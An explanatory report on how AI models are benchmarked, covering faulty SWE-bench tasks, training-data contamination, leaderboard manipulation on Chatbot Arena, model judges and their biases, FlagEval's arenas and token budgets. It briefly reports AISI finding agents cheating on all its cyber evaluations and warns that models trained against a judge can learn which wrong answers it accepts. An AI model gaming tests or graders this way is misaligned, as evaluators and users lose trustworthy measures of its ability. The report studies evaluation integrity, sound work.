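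### How many faulty questions get through

SWE-bench is a coding test made from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model must fix each bug without seeing the automatic tests used to check its fix. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, with three checking each one independently. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults survived this review. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report, such as a function with a particular name, and so rejected working fixes.

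OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the 82 faulty tasks it found (59.4% of the 138 audited) make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of those were unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%. Small differences between leading models could therefore come from the faults as much as from skill.

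OpenAI recommended that developers use a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It later audited that test too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken ones. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the broken tests accepted incomplete fixes. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

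### Training on the test

Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of public text and code. For example, the correct fixes for the bugs used in SWE-bench are public, along with the rest of each project's code.

OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, trying to make them recite it. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only its ID.

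### Training for the format

A developer can also raise a model's score without leaked questions, by training it for the type of question and the way the operator marks answers. A well-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, an American site later called LMArena and now Arena, where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. The site's operator said that Meta should have made this clearer and that the site would add the publicly released version (Willison, 2025). That version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

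The site's own data is useful for this kind of training. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tests. The experiment is some evidence about the live site, since Singh and colleagues put the correlation between ArenaHard and the site's results at 98.6%. LMArena, the site's operator, disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model judge instead of human voters. Nobody has measured the gain with real voters.

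### Entering many versions and publishing the best

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly examines how developers could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score, a practice that needs neither leaked questions nor special training. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, a company with its own models on the site, studied two million votes on 243 models. They found that in early 2025 Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

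This inflates scores even if all the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. If the random error in a score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N equally good entries will beat their true score by an average of

c(N) × σ,

where c(N) is about 0.56 for two entries, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

Singh and colleagues entered Aya-Vision-8B twice without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the model's true score on average. A 22-point lead on the site's scale means winning about 53% of votes against the other model.

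Real versions also differ from each other, which widens the range of scores. Two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper also reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, a figure The Decoder repeated. The two figures cannot both be right, since testing more variants can only raise the expected best score.

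LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped. They did, and chance alone would often produce a gap of 17 points, but the complaint was that a developer could keep the higher score and discard the other. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024.

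*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separately estimates the gain from 27 entries at 32 to 56 points. It uses only 4,676 matches in total, whereas a new model on the live site typically received 3,464 votes on its own. Random error shrinks as votes accumulate, so the live gain was probably smaller. Luck probably added 10 to 20 points at launch, and any further gain would have come from real differences between versions. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, but it is less good if the version that wins votes is not the best at anything else.

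The site has since changed some of its rules. In September 2025, LMArena (2025) announced that a score that includes votes from before a model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also promised a public list of retired models, because Singh and colleagues had found 205 that the site had quietly stopped showing and only 47 that it had listed as retired. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also required the developer of any model that gets a public score shortly before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the score if the developer does not.

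Arena still allows the disputed practice. A later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to stay public permanently and for a published limit on private tests, perhaps three at a time. The only limit in the policy is the capacity of Arena's system.

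Arena also has a commercial reason to please developers. According to LMArena (2026), it sells evaluation services to AI companies, and its customers and partners include OpenAI, Google and xAI. Those sales were running at more than $30 million a year by December 2025.

Private testing is only one way to manipulate a vote-based ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses public leaderboard data to study three others: strategic voting, choosing prompts that suit a model, and entering irrelevant models to change how the others rank. Each could lift a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. BAAI's FlagEval-Arena also ranks models by public votes, so its operators have reason to check for the same attacks.

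### Reporting only the good results

A company that publishes its own scores can leave out the bad ones. If two equally good models take 12 benchmarks and their scores differ only by chance, each will lead on six on average, and each company could truthfully publish a chart of six wins.

A company may also have good reasons for dropping a benchmark. OpenAI's audit supports its decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, but readers of an ordinary launch announcement rarely see such evidence. An outside platform removes much of the problem by choosing its tests in advance and publishing every result. CAISI went further with DeepSeek by comparing the company's own figures with results on held-out tests.

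### What each defence costs

Operators have four main ways to keep questions out of training data. None of them stops a developer from entering many versions or publishing selectively, so operators also need rules on entry and disclosure.

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Only the operator has the questions | A closed model's developer can see them during testing | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
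| Semi-private items | A few outsiders have some or all of the questions | Anyone with access can leak or train on them | The operator must control and disclose who has access |
| Fresh items | People find or write questions after developers have trained the models | Old types of question may still be familiar | Small tests that soon go out of date |
| Dynamic evaluation | Each run draws new or unseen questions | Repeated tests gradually reveal the bank | A large bank, and models that answer different questions |

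Held-out questions are vulnerable when operators test closed models, because the questions must be sent to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. A government can avoid this by running the model itself. In July 2026, NIST launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment (NIST, 2026). Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. This arrangement suits open-weight models best, because a company with a closed model would have to trust NIST with it, or NIST would have to trust the company's servers.

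FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how semi-private items can go wrong. ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, based on a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, reports that OpenAI funded the benchmark without disclosing it at first. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see them and their answers, apart from a held-out set. Its o3 model scored 25.3%, when no other model had passed 2%. The article calls this obvious cheating, but access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Comparing o3's score on the held-out set with its score on the rest would have been better evidence.

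### FlagEval's fresh questions

For the *FlagEval Findings Report*, the team wanted questions that had appeared online after most of the models were trained. To find university coursework, it searched for phrases such as "Spring 2025" together with "solutions", then kept problems with official answers short enough for a program to check. Team members searched in subjects they had studied so that they could verify the answers. They also tried the problems on several models in FlagEval-Arena and dropped those that almost every model solved, which left 41 questions.

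The other sets were also small:

- For word puzzles, the team took 31 *New York Times* Connections puzzles from May 2025 onwards, in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups. It also wrote 39 puzzles in the style of a quiz on American public radio, and used 19 after removing ambiguous or easy ones.
- For coding, it chose 36 problems from recent contests on the website LeetCode. Where it could not get the official tests, it had a model write test inputs and used verified solutions to work out the correct outputs.
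- For conversations over several turns, a model and human reviewers produced 63 sets of prompts.

The Connections puzzles also worked as a check for contamination. Models had scored very well on earlier puzzles, possibly because they had seen the answers. On the new puzzles, GPT-5 scored 94.4% and OpenAI's o3 scored 91.1%, so the best models really had mastered this type of puzzle.

Qin and colleagues describe their test as contamination-free "to some extent". They avoided reusing particular questions, but not types of question that models might have practised. For example, training on hundreds of old Connections puzzles gives a model an advantage on new ones, and that advantage has little to do with general reasoning. The researchers say that new types of task would be a better test but would take even more work to design. Some models also came out after the questions had appeared online.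 Lecturers may also reuse old problems, so the questions in a problem set dated spring 2025 are not necessarily new.

The small question sets make the scores imprecise. The team ran every question four times, and GPT-5 at its medium setting averaged 76.2% on the coursework against 73.2% for o3, a difference of just over one question. The published error bars show only the variation between runs, but with 41 questions, the choice of questions alone adds a margin of error of about 13 points.

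The questions also went out of date within months. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the team ran it once, and it correctly answered all 41 coursework questions and solved 96.8% of the Connections puzzles. Some of the questions had been online for months, so the model may have been trained on them, but the researchers saw similar results on newer prompts. They decided to stop updating the text part of the project and said they were "very pessimistic" about affordable tests that use automatically marked questions.

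### LLMEval-3 and a new test for each run

Dynamic evaluation makes a new test for every run. LLMEval-3 does this by drawing 1,000 questions from its bank, about 100 from each of ten subjects, including law, medicine and history. Within each subject, it matches the bank's mix of question types and then draws at random from narrower fields in proportion to their size. A server removes the answers and explanations, then gives out the questions in a fixed order and counts them. The draw doesn't depend on the model's performance, unlike in adaptive testing, which risks exposing the most informative questions by using them repeatedly.

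OpenAI's GPT-4o marks each answer from 0 to 3, mostly for correctness but also for the quality of the explanation. The total score is the share of available points:

S = (sum of the marks) / (1,000 × 3) × 100.

GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with human experts' marks, with a kappa of 0.907. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 would be perfect. Zhang and colleagues also report a relative score, which divides each model's score by the top model's and is meant to allow for models getting different questions. But their main table divides every score by the same number, 93.67, so the relative score leaves the ranking unchanged and doesn't correct for some models getting easier questions.

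The first version of *LLMEval-3* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 50 models over 20 months, and the later version covers nearly 60 over 30 months, up to December 2025. Each model took the test at least three times. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro came first with 93.67, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 91.23 and GPT-5 with 87.90. Most models did worst in literature, medicine and military studies. Giving GPT-4o access to web search raised its score by only 1.23 points.

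Scores levelled off at around 90, which the researchers attribute to limits on how much knowledge current models retain. Faulty questions or marking errors could have the same effect, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests. Two reviewers checked each of Fudan's original questions, one fewer than for SWE-bench Verified, where the reviewers missed many faults.

To show that LLMEval-3 suffers less from contamination than two public benchmarks, C-Eval and AGIEval, the researchers also blanked out parts of 1,000 questions from each test and gave six models three attempts to restore the missing text. Together, the models succeeded 494 times on LLMEval-3, 656 times on C-Eval, 743 times on the Chinese part of AGIEval and 509 times on its English part. So they seem to have memorised less of LLMEval-3 than of the Chinese public tests. OpenAI's o3-mini was an exception, restoring 75 passages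 from LLMEval-3 and 45 from C-Eval. The question bank was never entirely unseen, because universities had set the original questions as examinations and some had probably reached the web.

The evidence that contamination distorted the public rankings is weaker. The researchers compared how the tests ranked six models and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, none of them statistically significant. They argue that C-Eval overrated the two models that restored the most text, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro. But in their results, DeepSeek-V3 restored more of C-Eval than Doubao (136 versus 117), and C-Eval ranked DeepSeek-V3 lower than LLMEval-3 did.

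Even a bank of 220,000 questions gives limited protection. A developer that entered ten models for three runs each would receive up to 30,000 questions, nearly 14% of the bank. The bank has almost three versions of each original question on average, so those 30,000 would also reveal much of the content of other questions.

### Open questions or secret ones

Zhang and colleagues have now published all 220,000 questions along with their results. Other researchers can look for faulty questions, rerun the tests and find out whether scores plateau at 90 because of the models or the test. But developers can also train on the questions, so high scores from models trained after the release will be hard to interpret unless the group keeps adding new questions and doesn't publish them.

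The SWE-bench audits show the same conflict. OpenAI could find the faults because the tasks, tests and correct fixes were public, and models could recite the fixes for the same reason. If an operator had kept the tasks secret, models would have found it harder to memorise them, but outsiders could not have discovered that the tests rejected working code. Users would have had to trust the operator's quality checks, which had missed dozens of faulty tasks.

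An operator can publish a random sample of its questions and keep the rest secret. If it releases 200 of 1,000 questions and outside experts find faults in ten, they can estimate that about 5% of the whole set is faulty, give or take three points, without seeing the other 800. The operator must then stop using the 200 for scoring. The sample has to be random, because picking the best questions would make the whole test look better than it is.

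NIST recommends sharing a representative subset in this way, along with transcripts of what models did during the test. SWE-bench publishes its transcripts. After people discovered that models could look up fixes in a project's saved history, outsiders used the transcripts to work out how much this had affected the leaderboard. But transcripts can reveal the questions, so an operator with a secret test can publish only some transcripts.

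OpenAI suggests two precautions for operators that do publish. They can put a password on the files, which keeps out automatic web crawlers, and they can add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. The canary string works only if developers choose to filter for it.

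## Running the models and grading their answers

Once an operator has its questions, it must put them to each model, then collect and mark the replies. The *OpenCompass* paper describes how the Shanghai AI Laboratory's platform does this, from the tester's first choices to the final table of results.

### One job from start to finish

A tester might want to compare two models on three benchmarks, including MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. The tester lists the models and benchmarks in a configuration file and sets the prompt wording and marking method. A prompt can consist of the question alone ("zero-shot") or start with a few solved examples ("few-shot").

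OpenCompass pairs every model with every benchmark, which gives six combinations here. Its Partitioner component then splits these into smaller tasks so that many computers can work at once. For each model, it might split MATH into 25 tasks of 500 problems, each with its own output file. The Runner component sends the tasks to a single machine or a rented cluster and tracks them. It can restart tasks that fail, so a crash doesn't have to leave gaps in the results.

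The next step is inference, in which the model produces its replies. OpenCompass can query a model on the developer's servers or load an open-weight model onto the tester's own machines. Chat models write out their answers. For base models, which have only learned to continue a text, the software usually handles multiple-choice tests by measuring the probability the model assigns to each option and counting the most probable one as its answer.

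A second set of tasks loads the saved replies and the reference answers, removes differences in formatting and passes both to a grader. A component called the Summarizer then gathers the scores into a table and combines those for the parts of a benchmark by a rule the tester sets. At present, grading starts only after the model has answered every question in a benchmark, and benchmarks run one after another. The developers plan to overlap these steps. Because the replies are saved, a tester can grade them again under a different rule without rerunning the model.

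FlagEvalMM (He et al.), BAAI's software for testing models that handle images, separates the steps further by putting the marking on its own server, which sends out questions over the web and receives the answers. A model used as a judge may need different software from the model under test, and the separation prevents conflicts between the two.

### Rules, judges and cascades

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MATH of a correct answer in an unexpected format. The problem defines f(x) = √x and g(x) = x², and asks for f(g(f(g(f(8))))). Squaring undoes the square root, so the result is √8. The stored answer is 2√2, which is equal because √8 = √(4 × 2) = 2√2. The model replied √8, and a grader that compared the characters would mark it wrong.

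OpenCompass has three kinds of grader. Rule-based graders can pick out the letter of a multiple-choice answer, search for text that fits a pattern, or check whether two formulas are equal. The formula checker should accept √8, but it has to find the formula first, so it would probably have missed the answer if the model had written "the square root of eight".

A model judge could accept either version. It receives the question, the stored answer, the reply and a set of instructions. Under the general instructions published by Liu and colleagues, the judge labels each reply correct, incorrect or, if it breaks off, repeats itself or refuses to answer, invalid. The judge must also treat the stored answer as always right. This stops it from replacing a correct answer with its own mistake, but if the stored answer is wrong, the judge will fail every model that gets the question right.

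The third kind of grader is a cascade, in which a rule marks every reply first and the judge marks only those the rule rejects. For example, if a model gets 740 of 1,000 problems right and the rule recognises 700 of them, the judge marks the other 300 replies, of which 40 are correct. If it accepts 36 of those 40 and wrongly accepts 13 (5%) of the other 260, the final score is 749. That is nine too high, while the rule alone would have given a score 40 too low. The cascade uses 300 calls to the judge instead of 1,000.

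OpenCompass also has a parallel mode, in which the rule and the judge both mark every reply and a reply passes if either accepts it. If the judge is consistent, the score should be the same as in a cascade, because a reply that the rule accepts passes in both modes. The parallel mode costs more, but it shows the tester how often the two graders disagree. Neither mode can catch a reply that the rule wrongly accepts, such as the copied-out receipt that passes FlagEval's text-reading test. Operators who use a cascade should therefore make the rule strict, because the judge can overturn only the rule's rejections.

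The right verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. If the problem had asked the model to simplify √8, the reply √8 would be wrong, even though it equals the stored answer. Liu and colleagues listed more than 30 such patterns, including different units, missing parts of an answer and intervals that wrongly include an endpoint.

Programs use fixed rules to grade many of the tests for agents, which are models that use tools and work in several steps. A program checks, for example, whether the code an agent repaired passes its tests, or whether the agent found a secret string hidden in a computer system. These checks cover only the result, not how the agent got it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When an agent passes such a task, graders therefore need to check the transcript too.

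### How often judges mark correctly

Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Macau built VerifierBench, a test for judges, and trained a judge called CompassVerifier. They used OpenCompass to collect 1.3 million replies from 53 models. Three small models marked the replies, and the team dropped those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 marked the rest under several sets of instructions, and replies that got the same verdict each time became training data. People marked about 5,000 of the remaining replies, and 2,817 of these became the test.

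The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each of five judges got right. The number in CompassVerifier's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
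| CompassVerifier-3B | 76.3 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.8 |

The team removed the easy replies from the test, so judges would make far fewer mistakes on ordinary replies. But about 61% of the replies in the test were wrong or invalid, so a judge that rejected everything would score about 61%. GPT-4.1 scored roughly halfway between that and 100%. It did much better on multiple-choice answers (89.4%) than on formulas (68.6%).

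CompassVerifier had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test, although the two shared no replies. The team also tried it on the hard part of VerifyBench, a test from another group, where the 32B version scored 89.7% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8%. When the team replaced its own instructions with VerifyBench's, both models' scores fell by about three points. Two specialised judges from other groups could not follow the new instructions. Changing a judge's instructions can change the scores of the models it marks, even if their replies stay the same.

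When people checked the disputed replies, most were wrong, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that model judges tend to be too lenient. This is a problem for a cascade, where the judge sees mostly wrong replies.

Developers can also use a judge in training, by rewarding a model each time the judge accepts its answer. When the team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, this way, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 2.7% to 21.2%. Training with a rule-based grader raised it to only 8.9%, but the team had removed training problems with whole-number answers, which are easier for rules to grade. If developers train on the same judge that a platform uses for official scores, their models may learn which wrong answers it accepts, so it would be safer for the platform to use a different judge.

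### Judging answers that have no key

Essays and advice have no stored answer to grade against. BAAI describes AI-assisted grading in FlagEval as a way to make such subjective assessment faster and more objective. It is clearly faster than hiring people to read every answer, but its objectivity depends on how closely the AI's grades match those of careful readers and on whether its mistakes favour particular models.

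BAAI's own evidence on automatic scoring of images is discouraging. He et al. had three people rate each generated image and ran automatic scoring models on the same images. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the human scores for how well an image matched its prompt, but only 0.59 for how good it looked. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had the highest automatic score for looks, 89.92, against 81.00 for Tencent's Hunyuan-Image, but the human raters preferred Hunyuan-Image by 78.50 to 68.38. FlagEval ranks these models by the human scores.

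Models that judge text do better. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites an early finding that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge that picked between two answers at random would agree half the time, so 80% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. GPT-4o agreed with experts much more closely on LLMEval-3, but those questions have stored answers.

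The choice of judge makes a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured kappa on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.653, while three leading OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, averaged 0.467. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.720 and cost far less than the most expensive judges.

Judges also have biases, which do more damage than random errors because they do not average out. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests nine, including a tendency to side with whatever the majority supposedly believes. Three others matter most for rankings:

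- Position bias is a preference for the answer that comes first, or the one that comes second. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* puts it at 5–15%. An operator can run every comparison twice with the order reversed, and count a tie if the verdict changes.
- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers, whatever their quality.
- Family bias is a preference for answers from the judge's own model or its relatives.

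The evidence on verbosity bias is contradictory. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives a range of 10–20%, but *Reliability without Validity* audited 21 judges and found a bias below 0.011 in all of them. That audit used one set of instructions and one measure of length, and it warns against generalising. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images were more prone to verbosity bias than to position bias. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the bias also varies between model families, so a correction designed for one company's judge may not suit another's. Text judges have probably improved, but an operator would have to test its own judge to be sure.

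Family bias is harder to measure, because a judge may give higher scores to answers from its own model family simply because they are better. Researchers can separate bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that found a family preference after some adjustment for quality, and others that link the preference to familiarity, since judges tend to give higher scores to text they would have been likely to generate themselves.

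The usual advice is to choose a judge from a different model family than the models being tested. A general leaderboard cannot easily do this because all the best judges are also being ranked. On LLMEval-3, GPT-4o grades OpenAI's own models along with everyone else's. OpenAI's models did not rank first, but favouritism could still have affected the order further down.

### FlagEval-Arena

FlagEval-Arena follows LM Arena's format, in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote on them. It covers text models as well as models that answer questions about images or generate images and video. LM Arena gives voters four options: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. FlagEval-Arena adds two, "A is much better" and "B is much better".

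Zheng and colleagues count "much better" as a full win and "better" as three-quarters of a win. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its results against the others. Counting both kinds of vote equally barely changed the ranking, and the extra options seem mainly to have reduced the number of ties.

| | LM Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the first answer | 31.59% | 41.02% |
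| Votes for the second answer | 32.50% | 44.07% |
| Ties, including "both are bad" | 35.91% | 14.91% |
| Link between votes and length | 0.191 | 0.231 |
| Link between votes and headings | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Link between votes and lists | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Link between votes and bold text | −0.001 | 0.170 |

On FlagEval-Arena, the second answer won three percentage points more often than the first. If the site assigns models to the two positions at random, people have a slight position bias too.

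In March 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini led the text ranking with 1149 points, followed by ByteDance's Doubao-pro with 1135. Six of the top ten models were Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o was ninth, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was tenth with 1045 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, which were among the strongest in English, were not in the top ten. If the scale works like LM Arena's, o1-mini would beat Gemini 1.5 Pro only about 65% of the time.

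Several things could explain why this ranking differs from LM Arena's. BAAI advertised the site on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to reach people outside the AI industry. In a sample of about 2,000 prompts, 68% were requests for information and 13% were requests for help with writing, while 8% concerned programming and under 2% mathematics. Most strong models can handle requests for information or writing help, so the votes do little to separate them. BAAI also included mainly models from Chinese companies. Language also plays a part, since Claude 3.5 was missing from the top of LM Arena's own Chinese category too.

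FlagEval-Arena's voters also seem to respond more to presentation. In the table, their votes are much more strongly linked to formatting, especially bold text. When Zheng and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the scores moved closer together, o1-mini dropped from the first group to the third, and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo rose from the third to the first. They caution that the link between formatting and votes is only a correlation, because models that format their answers well may also write more thorough ones.

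FlagEval-Arena's traffic fell as people settled on a favourite chatbot and had less reason to compare two. The team added a mode that sends one prompt to several models and asks the visitor to rate each reply from one to five. Rating five models this way produces ten pairwise comparisons, but these provide less information than ten separate votes because they all reflect one person's taste on one question.

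### FlagEval Debate

BAAI started a second contest, FlagEval Debate, in 2024. Two models argue for and against a proposition and must respond to each other. *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), a post by the BAAI team on Hugging Face, gives three reasons for preferring this to an arena. Models in an arena often tie, so ranking them takes many votes. They never respond to each other, and voters often choose the style they like. In the debates, experts score the models on reasoning, depth of argument and language, and the audience votes separately.

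The site runs debates in four languages. In the early debates, one model argued both sides of a question about a Dutch man who had fathered 1,000 children through sperm donation, and other models agreed with their opponents when they should have disagreed. BAAI reduced these errors by rewriting the instructions to the models.

BAAI said that a few hundred debates were enough to show clear gaps between models, but it did not name the models or publish the experts' scores at that stage. The rules also make any ranking hard to interpret. Developers may tune their models for the contest, and BAAI expected tuning to improve results significantly. Of the 13 models on its list, five were tuned by their Chinese developers. BAAI set up the other eight itself, including all five American ones. A Chinese developer's win over OpenAI could therefore come from better tuning.

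Skill in debate also differs from accuracy, because a model must defend its assigned side even when that side is wrong. *Auto-Arena* (2025) uses a similar format without people. Two models question each other over several rounds, then a committee of model judges discusses the result and picks the winner. Across 15 models, its results had a 92% correlation with human preferences. Using models is much cheaper than hiring debate experts, though the judges can still share a bias.

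### How the prompt and the set-up move a score

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much a prompt can affect a model's scores. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, recommends a prompt that tells the model to give an explanation, a short exact answer and a level of confidence. CAISI used it for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On one of those tests, based on a Princeton contest, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.3%. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2 would have scored around 86–91% and looked clearly weaker than the others.

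CAISI does not explain the effect. The prompt contains no mathematical advice, so some of the gain may come from answers that are easier for a grader to find. In that case, the lower score would partly reflect the grading, as with the rejected √8.

Anyone repeating the test would need to know about other choices CAISI made. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a compressed version that stores the model's parameters as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. To check that compression had not hurt performance, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. For the American models, it had the developers' outer safety filters switched off in the capability tests so that refusals would not count as failures. It tested safeguards separately, and GLM-5.2's results there were mixed.

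Agents also need a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. CAISI used a standard one from Inspect and limited how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each agent could use. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token limit. Its 81.0% for GPT-5.5 is therefore hard to compare with the developer's own figure.

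Even the token budgets are hard to compare, because CAISI and AISI count tokens differently. CAISI adds up all the tokens the model writes, 23% of new input tokens and 2% of all input tokens, including text the model rereads at each step. AISI counts every token equally. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and takes in five million, of which 300,000 are new. CAISI would count 200,000 + 69,000 + 100,000 = 369,000 tokens, and AISI would count 5.2 million.

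### How computing limits hide ability

AISI has tested what happens when agents get much larger budgets. It had already found, in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, that small budgets understate what recent models can do in hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the summer of 2026, extends this to other subjects:

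- Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.
- About 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more.
- No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. That difference cuts the doubling time by more than a third, for example from 4.7 months to 2.9.

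A low token limit seems to cut off the longest tasks first, because the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work can take billions. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running their code.

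In AISI's main experiment, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with five attempts per task and up to 30 million tokens per attempt. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, but they received feedback on whether each answer was right in only one of the two versions of the test.

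Repeated submissions improved scores on all the benchmarks, and telling models whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. That feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for exam questions, since someone who already knows the right answer has little reason to ask.

Repeated attempts also make grading errors more serious, so a judge accurate enough to grade one attempt may be too lenient for dozens. GPT-4o-mini graded the Humanity's Last Exam answers in this experiment. If a judge accepts 1% of wrong answers and a model submits 50 different ones, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in practice, and the software stopped agents that kept giving the same answer.

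McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores across budgets instead of a single score. METR (2026) takes a similar view but sees no need for a curve if the budget is reasonable and scores stay flat as spending rises. Testers have to try more than one budget to find out whether scores stay flat, which is expensive when each attempt uses millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves money by ending runs once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

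## How adaptive testing chooses the next question

A single attempt at a long task can use millions of tokens, so operators have good reason to ask fewer questions. A fixed test usually contains many that they could drop. Suppose five models take the same 500 questions, and all five get the same 310 right and the same 90 wrong. The ranking then depends entirely on the other 100, so 2,000 of the 2,500 answers the operator paid for don't help to show which model is stronger.

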